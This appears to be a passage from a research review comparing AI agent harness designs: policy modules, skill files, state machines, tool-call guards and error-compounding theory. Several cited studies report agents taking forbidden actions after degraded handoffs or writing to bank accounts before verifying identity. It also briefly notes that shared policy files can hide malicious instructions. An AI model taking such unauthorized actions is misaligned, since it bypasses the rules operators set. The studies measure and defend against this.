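In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents office tasks with an unmet condition, such as a document that nobody may send until the security team approves it. One agent correctly identified the missing approval, and a second agent then had to act on a written handoff without seeing the company's policy. When the handoff had passed through several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the texts no longer treated the condition as binding, and the second agent chose the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. When the handoff described the approval as something for others to deal with later,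 76.7% of the texts no longer treated it as binding, and the second agent chose the forbidden action in 60.8% of cases. The texts often still mentioned the approval but described it as a formality.

Sun and colleagues then repaired a set of damaged handoffs by restoring four items: an explicit label to stop, the unmet condition, the person who could resolve it and a permitted alternative. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, the stop label alone was enough, while the unmet condition alone left 73.4% of agents choosing the forbidden action. For someone writing a harness policy, this means that a task file that reads "approval is missing" is much weaker than one that reads "do not send until security approves". The percentages do not estimate how often ordinary handoffs fail, because the tasks were synthetic and the test conditions were chosen to put pressure on the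 constraint.

The other experiment is about knowledge built up over several attempts. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In each one, either a single agent played eight lives and remembered them all, or eight agents played one life each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. By the end, the chain of eight agents had learned about as much as the single agent knew after four lives. A designer could state all the rules of a world in 300 characters, so the length of the notes was not the main obstacle.

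Liu separated the causes by changing one thing at a time. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives, the loss disappeared, so replacing the agent did no harm by itself. When the agents still received only 300 characters, but each note's writer could read the complete record, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds with the largest losses. Most of the loss therefore came from writing summaries of summaries. Instructions to record evidence or keep a structured ledger made little difference.

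The runtime can avoid this because it keeps the children's reports and files on disk. A parent preparing a third attempt can reread the records of the first two instead of relying on the latest `RESPONSE.md`, but only if the policy includes that instruction. *Harness as a Language* (2026) implements the same remedy in code. Its framework, JAZ, stores everything an agent has seen in program variables, and an agent can pass a variable to its successor without copying the text. In one run, an agent that had inherited its task through 65 successive delegations could still search the whole history. Agents in the comparison system had to copy the history into each new prompt themselves, and in nearly every run they eventually stopped.

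### Adding one module at a time

With a written policy, a researcher can add or remove a paragraph and see what changes. Pan and colleagues tested eight such paragraphs, which they call modules. Under *file-backed state*, an instruction or result counts as passed on only once it exists as a named file. *Verifier separation* gives one candidate answer to an agent that may judge but not repair it. *Markdown memory* keeps running notes under fixed headings, and *context compression* shortens the conversation after saving the important state. The other four deal with written evidence, retries, multiple candidate answers and the use of extra agents.

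Some of the effects on OSWorld look large. The sample is very probably 36 tasks, because every score corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 36 and the March version describes 36 recorded runs of its desktop harness. The table converts the scores on that assumption.

| Policy | OSWorld score (%) | Tasks solved out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| No added module | 44.4 | 16 |
| File-backed state | 58.3 | 21 |
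| Verifier separation | 52.8 | 19 |
| Markdown memory | 50.0 | 18 |
| Context compression | 36.1 | 13 |

The 13.9-point gain from file-backed state is five tasks. Even if the agent still solved every task it had solved without the module, five changes all in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in sixteen. The evidence is weaker still if the agent gained eight tasks and lost three, for the same net gain. The other differences in the table are two or three tasks each.

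The effects were much smaller on SWE-bench, where the sample was larger, probably all 500 tasks. Verifier separation raised the score by 0.2 points, or one task, while context compression lowered it by one point and markdown memory by 2.8. File-backed state helped there too. Pan and colleagues conclude that files which later agents can reopen carry a run's state more reliably than summaries or free-form notes. Liu's experiment independently supports this, and file-backed state was also the best addition on OSWorld in the March version. The idea is probably right, but a gain of 14 points is unlikely.

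A paragraph is easy to remove, but removing it also shortens the prompt and makes the remaining instructions more prominent. Pan and colleagues raised this problem in March and noted that the fixed runtime policy may already supply some of what a module is meant to add. Dropping a paragraph is therefore a less exact test than switching off a function in code.

Individual cases from the March version show why a sensible module can fail to help. A check helps to the extent that it tests what the final evaluation will test. On one bug in Django, the verifier reran the relevant tests and inspected the resulting database query, and the benchmark agreed that the patch was correct. On a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, a separate verifier declared the problem solved, but the official test still failed. The agent had fixed that bug with no added module and with the retry module, but failed with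 each of the other five modules then in the study.

One success credited to the retry module is less convincing. The basic agent had failed to fix a bug in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. With the module, the agent fixed it on the first attempt and never retried. Pan and colleagues believe that having to define success in advance focused the work. They may be right, but the basic agent might also have fixed the bug if it had simply been run again.

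### What stays in code

Pan and colleagues keep permissions, parsing and evaluation in code. A constraint written in natural language can be incomplete, become weaker when paraphrased, or be interpreted differently by different models.

One clause in the README policy belongs in code. Line 2 names the one file that may change, but a child that misreads its task can still edit another. A sandbox that grants write access only to README.md would prevent this. Sun and colleagues found a similar advantage when the second agent had to look up the permission before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero, even though the handoff was as misleading as before.

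Stages and retries could also move back into code without anyone programming them by hand. *COVENANT* (2026), like ARTIC, translates a written workflow into a controller that enforces it. With this controller, the agent made 1.26 times as many model calls as the unassisted agent and took 2.48 times as long, a much larger delay than Pan and colleagues' runtime added to a plain prompt.

*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) recommends treating policies that remain in text like source code, with version control, adversarial review and checks that the document has not drifted from its purpose. This matters more once people share policies, because a document that directs an agent's tools and delegation is also an easy place to hide a malicious instruction. Pan and colleagues advise users to track where a policy came from, review it, and run it under restricted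 permissions in a sandbox.

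## State machines against written skill files on the same tasks

A bank's agent has to confirm a customer's identity before it changes an account. An engineer can put that rule in a document for the model to read, or build it into a program that controls when the model may act. Pan and colleagues' comparison of text with code could not show which works better, because the two versions ran on different base agents. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* by keeping the model, the tools and the simulated customer the same and changing only how the agent received its procedure.

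The comparison used the 97 banking tasks of τ-Knowledge. The bank's knowledge base has 698 documents, and an average task draws on about 19 of them. Many tools appear only in those documents, under names such as `close_bank_account_7392` that a model cannot guess. The agent solves a task only if it makes every required call and leaves the bank's database exactly as it should be.

### Three agents in one notation

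Let *h* be the history of the conversation, θ the benchmark's standard instructions and *M* the model, which chooses the next action *a*. The unaided agent, or baseline, is then

*a* ~ *M*(θ, *h*)

The second agent has skill files, Σ, added to its instructions:

*a* ~ *M*(θ + Σ, *h*)

The third runs inside a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of phases. In phase φ, the program adds a short instruction ιᵩ and allows only the actions in a set *A*ᵩ:

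*a* ~ *M*(θ + ιᵩ, *h*), with *a* in *A*ᵩ

Ordinary code, and not the model, then works out the next phase from the current one and the program's record of the conversation.

A skill file, a format Anthropic proposed, is a document that tells a model when and how to do a certain kind of work. Lim and colleagues wrote three skill files. One lists the conditions, order and arguments of banking operations, one describes how to deal with a customer, and one explains how to search the documents. Together the files add about 4,600 tokens. Unlike Pan and colleagues' policies, they have no runtime of their own, and the model can ignore them.

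The state machine goes through the phases of greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution and confirmation. It keeps a queue of the customer's requests, sorts them into a permitted order, limits retries and prompts the model again if the model returns text in a phase that requires a tool call.

Lim and colleagues point out that a smaller set of actions cannot improve on the best possible behaviour. But real models often choose badly, so a program that removes bad choices could still raise their scores, and an experiment is needed to find out whether it does. The skill files also contain much more procedural text than the state machine's short instructions, so the experiment does not purely compare text with code.

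### Success with perfect and noisy retrieval

Each agent ran with five models and two kinds of retrieval. With perfect retrieval, the documents needed for the task were already in the prompt. With noisy retrieval, the agent had to find them using a small search model. Every agent attempted each task once. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Perfect: baseline | Perfect: skill files | Perfect: state machine | Noisy: baseline | Noisy: skill files | Noisy: state machine |
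|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 46.2 | 48.4 | 20.0 | 21.1 | 20.0 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 52.7 | 49.5 | 38.8 | 14.7 | 18.9 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.1 | 28.1 | 14.7 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 6.2 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 20.8 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 9.4 |

Retrieval mattered far more than the choice of agent. On average, skill files made no difference. Across all ten pairings of model and retrieval, the agent with skill files solved 73 tasks that the baseline failed and failed 71 that the baseline solved. An earlier version of the paper reported gains on four of the five models, but these disappeared once Lim and colleagues compared the agents task by task.

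The average combines two kinds of retrieval that gave different results. Among tasks where the two agents disagreed, skill files won 36 of 85 (42.4%) with perfect retrieval and 37 of 59 (62.7%) with noisy retrieval. The difference between these win rates is statistically significant (p = 0.016), although neither rate differs significantly from 50% (p = 0.19 for perfect retrieval and 0.067 for noisy retrieval). The test treats the 144 disagreements as independent, but the same 97 tasks recur for every model, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

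Lim and colleagues conclude that skill files make up for information the agent lacks and add little when it already has the right documents. This is plausible, but one of the three files is about searching, which helps only when there is something to search for. The gain with noisy retrieval could therefore come mostly from better searches rather than from the banking procedures. Testing the agent with one file at a time would show which explanation is right.

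*SkillsBench* (2026) reports a much larger benefit from skills, which raised average success from 33.9% to 50.5% over 87 tasks and 18 pairings of model and harness. Its skills come paired with the tasks, whereas Lim and colleagues' three files had to serve all 97 tasks. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that almost all the evidence for skills comes from settings where someone picked the right skill by hand.

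With perfect retrieval, the state machine had significantly lower success than the baseline on four of the five models, all except Qwen3.5-Flash. With noisy retrieval, only the drop for DeepSeek-v4-Pro was significant, partly because the other models' success rates were already low. The state machine also cost more than the baseline in five of the six pairings with recorded costs, because its retries and repeated requests added model calls.

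### Better actions, but no more solved tasks

Skill files did raise the share of writes (tool calls that change the bank's records) with correct arguments in all ten pairings, by 1.2 to 11.1 points. The state machine lowered that share in nine of the ten, including a drop from 51.5% to 16.7% with Haiku 4.5 and perfect retrieval.

Task success didn't follow because a task needs a median of eight writes, and one wrong write usually makes the whole task fail. If each write is correct with probability *q*, independently of the others, all eight are correct with probability *q*⁸. An agent would need 91.7% accuracy per write to solve half of these tasks, and 98.7% to solve 90% of them. The table applies this formula to the results with perfect retrieval. In each cell, the baseline comes first and the agent with skill files second.

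| Model | Correct writes (%) | All eight correct, by the formula (%) | Tasks actually solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 72.2 → 79.0 | 7.4 → 15.2 | 46.2 → 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 76.2 → 79.1 | 11.4 → 15.3 | 52.7 → 49.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 51.5 → 55.1 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 25.0 → 15.6 |

For Haiku, the formula predicts a gain of about a third of a point, too small to detect in 97 tasks. But the agents solved far more tasks than the formula predicts, so their errors must cluster in some tasks rather than occur independently. Tasks that need fewer writes are also easier. If skill files correct two of the five wrong writes in a failed task, accuracy goes up but the task still fails. Clustering probably explains the result better than compounding does. The accuracy figure also excludes required writes that the agent never attempted.

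### A check on the phase and a check on the tool

Lim and colleagues call a write unauthorized if it comes before the agent has successfully verified the customer's identity. Preventing such writes is a main purpose of the state machine, but it did so unreliably. Haiku 4.5 with perfect retrieval started with the highest rate, making at least one unauthorized write in 41.7% of tasks. The state machine reduced this to 11.7%, while skill files reduced it to 15.6% with a smaller loss of task success. For Qwen3.5-Flash with noisy retrieval, skill files reduced the rate from 14.6% to 3.1%, while the state machine reduced it only to 13.5%. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash with noisy retrieval, the state machine raised the rate from 2.1% to 9.5%.

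The fault is that the program checks for verification only when it classes the conversation as being in the execution phase. If the customer has not passed, it goes back to the verification phase. The write tools have no check of their own. Suppose a customer asks what it costs to close an account and then asks to close it. The program may still class the conversation as a request for information, a branch that skips verification. If the model then calls the closing tool, the check never runs. The list of allowed actions for that phase should still block the call, so some of the lists must have included write tools.

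Lim and colleagues then moved the same rule to the tools. To the baseline agent, which has no phases and can use every tool, they added code that intercepts any write attempted before a successful verification and returns an instruction to verify first. They tested this version with DeepSeek-v4-Pro and perfect retrieval.

| Agent | Tasks with an unauthorized write (%) | Tasks solved (%) | Cost per task |
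|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3 | 46.2 | $0.009 |
| State machine, check on the phase | 4.4 | 20.0 | $0.016 |
| Baseline with a check on the write tools | 0.0 | 49.0 | $0.022 |

None of the 467 writes in the last row came before verification, because the code makes that impossible. The more informative finding is that success did not fall. This was still an easy test, because this model broke the verification rule in only four of 93 baseline tasks. Haiku, which broke it in 41.7%, would have been a harder test. Lim and colleagues attribute the extra cost to longer conversations, but enforcing a rule that the model rarely breaks seems unlikely to more than double the average cost.

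A program should therefore enforce this kind of guarantee at the action it is meant to control, and base it on a recorded fact. The tool check depended on whether a verification call had succeeded, whereas the phase check relied on the program's guess about the conversation. The tool check guarantees only that verification comes before the action, so an agent that has verified the customer can still close the wrong account.

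Measured rates of rule-breaking also depend on which model plays the customer. With GPT-4o mini as the customer, Qwen3.5-Flash made unauthorized writes in 32.0% of tasks with perfect retrieval, and skill files appeared to reduce that rate greatly. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the customer, the baseline rate was 10.4% and the benefit of skill files disappeared.

### Rules at the tool call in other experiments

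Other systems enforce rules at the tool call. The one in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) rejects calls made before the required authentication, and *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into checks on tool calls.

In one test, such checks raised task success as well as compliance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used airline tasks from τ²-bench in which the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. Adding four checks on writes raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a second set of runs with new random seeds. The share of tasks solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A forbidden cancellation leaves the airline's database wrong, so blocking it can let the task succeed. In the banking tasks, an unauthorized write may be the right write made too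 early, which could be why blocking it had little effect on success.

Nearly all of the airline gain came from the check on cancellations, which blocked 161 calls, all of them correctly. A check on baggage changes blocked 42 calls, 40 of which the agent should have made. On retail tasks, where the tools already enforce their own rules, the checks did not help. Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested their checks on the same airline tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

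Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote rules for tool calls in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A call goes ahead only if a permission covers it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and every check runs without error. (Reddy and colleagues instead let a call through if the check itself crashes.) With five Qwen models on τ²-bench, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, and guarded agents made none.

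The guard's effect on success may depend on what its refusals include. With bare refusals, success fell significantly, from 72.7% without the guard to 68.9%. When refusals included the broken rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from either of the other scores. Agents given a reason repeated blocked calls less often.

Sankar and colleagues proved that their program applies its rules correctly, but the proof would not catch a rule mistranslated from the original policy. It also does not cover whether the customer had agreed to an action. In the τ²-bench experiments, a separate model call decided this and was sometimes wrong. The guarantees in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of such checks, likewise depend on tests that the paper takes as given. In one of its examples, a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, a program can look up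 the recipient on a list, but recognizing personal information in free text takes judgement.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured what happens when that judgement is wrong. Their agent worked through a purchasing plan while the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned finished ones again. A run succeeded only if the agent carried out every requested and permitted step exactly once, and no other steps. On ten-step plans, Qwen3-235B without reasoning succeeded in 38% of runs when it had only the conversation. It succeeded in 55% with an accurate checklist, 84% when a program gave it instructions each turn, and 98% when the program also blocked forbidden steps. With reasoning on, the gap between the first and last conditions narrowed, with success rates of 80% and 95%.

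Before applying its rules, the program used a model call to identify which step the user meant. With the usual wording, it was correct every time. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the requests, it was still correct about 97.7% of the time, but success with enforcement fell from 100% to 78%. A run has 44 turns, so a 2.3% error rate means about one mistake per run. On a different benchmark, where the agent had to recognize from free text when to act, enforcing the program's decisions lowered a smaller model's score from 63% to 55%. The phase check in the banking experiment had the same weakness.

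Zhang and colleagues also tried their approach on the airline tasks, where refusing forbidden writes raised Qwen3-235B's success from 39% to 54%. Showing the agent the relevant facts without refusing anything gave 52%, so most of the gain may have come from better information. Enforcement clearly added a guarantee, since no write that broke the program's rules went through.

### Where state machines did better

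Two experiments with other state machines contradict the poor result in the banking tasks. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) turned customer-support procedures into graphs. They compared an agent that had the whole procedure in its prompt with one that received a single step at a time from a program, which chose each next step based on the results of tool calls. Over 703 conversations, the state machine raised GPT-4o's score from 0.564 to 0.717. The score measures whether the agent made exactly the expected tool calls in the right order, with the right arguments.

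When every tool worked and the customer supplied all the details, GPT-4o scored 0.871 with the full prompt and 0.873 with the state machine. When a tool failed, it scored 0.511 with the prompt, because it often continued despite the failure, and 0.857 with the state machine. Balaji and colleagues generated the test cases from the same graphs that drove the state machine, which gives the state machine an advantage. Even so, a program that stops after a failed call relies on a recorded fact, as the check on the write tools did.

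*HEXIS* (WorldBuilder013 and Li, 2026) used a model to compile skill files into state machines. On spreadsheet, mathematics, data-analysis and document tasks, with four models, the compiled version beat the same skill read as text in 15 of 16 settings, by 16.2 points on average. The compiler also learned from records of practice runs, which the agent reading the original skill never saw. But when the model received the compiled machine only as a prompt, with nothing to enforce it, success fell by an average of 16.8 points, so the extra information cannot account for the whole gain.

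The gains were largest in mathematics, at 31 to 38 points, and smallest in data analysis, at one or two questions out of 51. In mathematics, the agents reading the skill met all the requirements for delivering answers and using tools in only 23% to 79% of tasks, depending on the model, while the compiled versions met them in at least 92%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from delivering answers properly rather than from better mathematics.

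WorldBuilder013 and Li built a separate machine for each skill, and Balaji and colleagues built one for each procedure. The banking agent used a single sequence of conversational phases for all 97 tasks and had to infer which phase it was in. Its failure is good evidence against that design but weak evidence against state machines in general. A fairer test would give the banking agent a separate machine for each operation, such as closing an account or disputing a charge, and advance each machine only on the results of tool calls.

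## The theoretical case that the harness limits reliability

The banking tasks needed a median of eight writes, but a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one run, so even rare errors add up. The theoretical case that the harness limits reliability rests on this accumulation of errors and on the claim that only the harness can give the model the memory and feedback it needs to correct itself.

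### How errors compound

The formula for eight correct writes extends to a run of any length. If each step independently succeeds with probability *p* and one error ruins the task, an agent completes *N* steps with probability *p*ᴺ. With 99% success per step, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. If the harness catches and repairs 80% of the failures, only 0.2% of steps stay wrong, and the agent completes 100 steps about 82% of the time (0.998¹⁰⁰).

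Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls to some level *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a success rate of one half, the limit is 69 steps without repairs and 347 with them.

A more reliable model could produce the same large gain. If it made one error in 500 steps instead of one in 100, it would also reach 82%, without any repairs. Compounding is therefore a reason to reduce uncorrected errors, but it doesn't by itself favor doing so in the harness.

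The 82% also assumes that repairs never do any damage. If the harness's check spoiled one good step in 200, success over 100 steps would drop to about 50%. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage on simulated household tasks with a small model, Qwen3-14B. They split each run into two branches, and in one of them the harness queried the environment again and gave the model a fresh observation. When the model had been working from out-of-date information, the fresh observation rescued 17 of 106 runs and ruined 10. When the model's information was already correct, the fresh observation rescued 2 runs and ruined 6.

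A repair rate of 80% is also high compared with what a small model manages alone. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B later recovered from only about 19% of its erroneous steps. *ReflectPO* then trains the model to recover from its errors, so the repair rate depends partly on the model.

### When the steps are not independent

Real errors are not independent, so the formula can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If half of all runs have no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average error rate is still 1%, but 57% of runs get through 100 steps instead of the 37% the formula predicts. The formula is too optimistic when errors make later errors more likely, because the success rate per step then falls below the 99% the run started with.

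*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found that long chains succeed far more often than they would if each segment failed independently. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of short segments when they were run separately, which would imply a pass rate of about 35% for chains of 20, but the model passed 72.7% of the chains. Part of the gap comes from the grading, since a chain can pass without repeating every intermediate check that the separate segments had to pass.

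Errors also tend to follow one another. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the runs with labels for every step, a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Task difficulty explains some of this, because a hard task produces errors throughout.

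Sinha and colleagues removed this confound with an experiment. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and on each turn the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. They planted wrong answers in the history. The more they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. A developer could therefore reduce this source of error by changing the model or by having the harness keep wrong answers out of the history.

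*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple model that allows for recovery. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed for good. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*, and a contaminated run recovers with probability *r* or fails with probability *b*. With *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05, raising *r* from 0 to 0.25 increases the share of runs that have not failed after 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. Without recovery, the agent would have to make errors roughly a fifth as often to match that. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why an agent's ability to recover can matter as much as its accuracy. The model does not specify whether *r* is a property of the harness, the language model or the task.

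### The closed-loop argument

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, assign recovery to the harness. They borrow the idea of a closed loop from control theory, where a controller observes the result of each action and uses it to adjust the next one. Their argument has four premises:

1. At step *t* the agent has a state *s*ₜ, made up of its context and any stored memory. The model receives only *c*(*s*ₜ), the part that the harness puts in the prompt, and chooses an action *a*ₜ from it.
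2. The model remembers nothing between steps except what the harness includes in the next prompt.
3. The model can correct itself only through feedback, and the harness decides how each observation *o*ₜ reaches it.
4. The harness produces the next state from the old state, the action and the observation: *s*ₜ₊₁ = update(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ).

They conclude that adaptation, recovery and coherence over a long task are properties of the harness, and they attribute these properties to three quantities.

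*Stability* means that the agent is not expected to move away from its goal. If *V*(*s*) is the distance from state *s* to the nearest state that satisfies the goal, a run is stable when E[*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) | *s*ₜ] ≤ *V*(*s*ₜ) at every step. *Context drift* is how far the context window's contents have moved from the original task. Zhang and colleagues define it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between numerical representations of the current and starting contexts (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). *Control lag* is the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and a corrective message reaching the model.

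Suppose the agent's edit in the README task breaks the diagram. If the harness never draws the diagram, the model gets no sign of the fault. If the harness draws it but reports the error five steps later, the control lag is five, and the model may build on the broken version in the meantime. If compaction then removes the request for a diagram, the context has drifted. Zhang and colleagues accept that a better model will break the diagram less often, but argue that what happens after a fault depends on the harness and "does not improve when the model is upgraded".

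The premises are broadly right for ordinary harnesses, and they show that a model cannot react to information the harness withholds, such as a test result. But the conclusion is stronger than they support, because the model's action is also an input to the update in premise 4.

An agent can legitimately be described with different parts as the "controller", but such a description cannot show which part causes most failures. In robotics, the controller is usually the part that chooses the actions, which here would be the model. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (Paul, 2026) compares several control-theoretic accounts of agents and finds that they differ in what they treat as controlled, including the choice of tool, the routing of work between agents and the context. In Paul's own account, the model is the "plant", the thing being controlled.

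### Whether the three quantities belong to the harness

Stability depends on the model by its own definition. The expected distance after the next step is

E[*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) | *s*ₜ] = Σₐ π(*a* | *c*(*s*ₜ)) · E[*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) | *s*ₜ, *a*]

where π is the model's probability of choosing each action. The harness and the task determine where each action leads, and the model determines how likely each action is. Suppose the harness reports a failed test, and the model can either fix the fault, which brings it one unit closer to the goal, or ignore it, which takes it one unit further away. A model that fixes the fault 70% of the time gets closer by 0.4 units on average. A model that fixes it 30% of the time gets further away by the same amount, so the same harness is stable at this step with one model and unstable with the other.

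The definition also counts an agent that does nothing as stable. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent that had to get help from a coworker, sent its question to the wrong person and spent its last 81 turns waiting for a reply. Its distance from the goal never increased during those turns.

Context drift depends on the model whenever the model helps decide what stays in the context. In *CTXAgent*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same harness, the same tools for shortening the history and the same paragraph of guidance. In three sessions of more than 100 turns each, Claude Opus 5.5 compacted its history three or four times per session. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in one of the three sessions, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder never did.

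The differences affected cost more than success. Almost all the models recalled the planted facts whether or not they managed their own context, and few of the changes in score were large. *CTXAgent* is therefore good evidence that the model partly determines its own context, but weak evidence that this makes an agent more reliable. *AutoCompact* (2026) adds support for the claim about reliability. It trained a coding model to decide when to compact and what to keep, and the same trained model passed fewer tasks when the harness ignored its requests to compact.

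Even if the harness decides when to compact the context, the model usually writes the summary, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Cursor's Composer among the production models whose training includes compaction. The harness still plays a part. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) found that models without such training could manage their own context once they had a short rubric on when to do it.

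Zhang and colleagues' measure of drift also counts useful additions to the context as drift. In any long coding task, the context should move away from the original prompt as it fills with source files and test results. A harness that discarded everything except the original prompt would score zero for drift. For practical use, they propose a better measure, the share of relevant files, tests and constraints still in the context.

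Control lag has the best claim to be a harness property, since it covers only problems that the harness detects and ends when the message arrives. For the same reason, it leaves out much of what determines recovery, because the model still has to act on the message. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, with a Claude model as the annotator. In 72% of them, the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the evidence. Some of that evidence was already in an agent's input, where a faster harness would have made no difference. (The sample contained only failures, so it says nothing about how often agents do act on such evidence.)

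A shorter lag isn't always better, either. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, on 93 tasks that the model could solve undisturbed, replacing out-of-date information immediately raised success by 7.5 points, while replacing it one action later raised success by 11.8. The sample is too small to show that waiting helps, but the result doesn't support the idea that each step of delay lowers success.

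Rahman and colleagues' results conflict more directly with the closed-loop argument. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and recovery depended on the task and the environment's feedback, "not on the agent framework". Coding agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed those mistakes, while computer-use agents noticed theirs but stayed stuck. The study was observational and compared a few established harnesses, all of which pass the environment's output to the model. It suggests that feedback is essential, as Zhang and colleagues argue, but that once a harness provides it, other differences between harnesses may matter less.

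Some failures come from the harness alone. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

Zhang and colleagues respond to the objection that better models will need less harness by pointing out that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved. They also cite Anthropic's experience of harness assumptions going out of date. But with Anthropic's context resets, a model upgrade removed the problem the harness had been handling.

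### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Zhang and colleagues follow the closed-loop argument with a claim about benchmark scores, which they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. Let *B*(*M*, *H*) be the score of model *M* in harness *H*. Harness variance, HV(*M*), is the variance of the score when the model stays the same and the harness changes. Model variance, MV(*H*), is the variance when the harness stays the same and the model changes. The thesis is that HV is often comparable to MV or larger, and may dominate it in many current evaluations.

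The thesis covers only frontier models of comparable ability on long tasks, in which the agent has to use tools, manage its context and recover from errors over many steps. According to Zhang and colleagues, an experiment within this scope would refute the thesis if it ran several models in several harnesses and found that MV, averaged over the harnesses, was larger than HV, averaged over the models. Their own grid of models and harnesses supported the thesis, as did the leaderboard gaps they cite, whereas *MedicalHarness* found more model variance with smaller open models.

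The closed-loop argument makes the thesis plausible but does not imply it. If every available harness had the same control lag, that lag would add nothing to harness variance, even if it came entirely from the harness. How much scores vary depends on how different the harnesses are, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure that difference.

The restriction to comparable models also favours the thesis. Models chosen for their similar scores will usually have a small MV, but the experimenter can still compare a bare harness with an elaborate one. Zhang and colleagues concede that "comparable" has no independent definition yet and currently relies on leaderboards whose scores already depend on the harness. In a fair test, the experimenter would choose the harnesses by a similar rule, for example by taking those that developers use.

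A large HV also would not show that the harness is a binding constraint in the usual sense, meaning that a better harness would improve the result. HV can be large because some harnesses are poor, even if the best one leaves little room for improvement. It can also be small because every harness has the same fault.

### Separating model, harness and interaction

If an experiment runs every model in every harness, the total variance of the scores divides exactly into three parts:

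Var(*B*) = model effect + harness effect + interaction

The model effect is the variance of the models' average scores across harnesses. The harness effect is the variance of the harnesses' average scores across models. The interaction is the variance that remains because some models suit some harnesses better than others.

The table shows three invented experiments, each with models A and B in harnesses 1 and 2. It uses population variances, so two scores of 60 and 50 have a variance of 25.

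| | Matched pairs | No interaction | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in harness 1 | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| A in harness 2 | 50 | 55 | 53 |
| B in harness 1 | 50 | 55 | 51 |
| B in harness 2 | 60 | 45 | 51 |
| Model effect | 0 | 25 | 16 |
| Harness effect | 0 | 25 | 9 |
| Interaction | 25 | 0 | 9 |
| Average HV | 25 | 25 | 18 |
| Average MV | 25 | 25 | 25 |

In the first experiment, both models and both harnesses average 55, so neither the model nor the harness has an effect of its own, and all the variance comes from their interaction. But changing either one while keeping the other fixed moves the score by ten points, so HV and MV are both 25.

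The second experiment has the same HV and MV as the first, and so the same ratio of 1, but here a buyer can choose the model and the harness separately, because model A is better in both harnesses and harness 1 is better for both models. In the first experiment, neither model nor harness is better overall, and the buyer has to choose among two good pairings and two bad ones. Reporting only the ratio hides this difference. Zhang and colleagues recommend also reporting the interaction and how often the ranking of two models reverses between harnesses, which would reveal it.

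*MedicalHarness* proves the general relationship for balanced experiments, in which every model runs in every harness the same number of times:

average HV = harness effect + interaction

average MV = model effect + interaction

With the model fixed, a harness's score differs from that model's average by the harness's own effect plus the interaction for that pair. When this difference is squared and averaged over all pairs, the cross terms cancel, so HV equals the variance of the harness effects plus the variance of the interactions. By the same argument with the harness fixed, MV equals the variance of the model effects plus the same interaction variance. HV is therefore larger than MV exactly when the harness effects vary more than the model effects.

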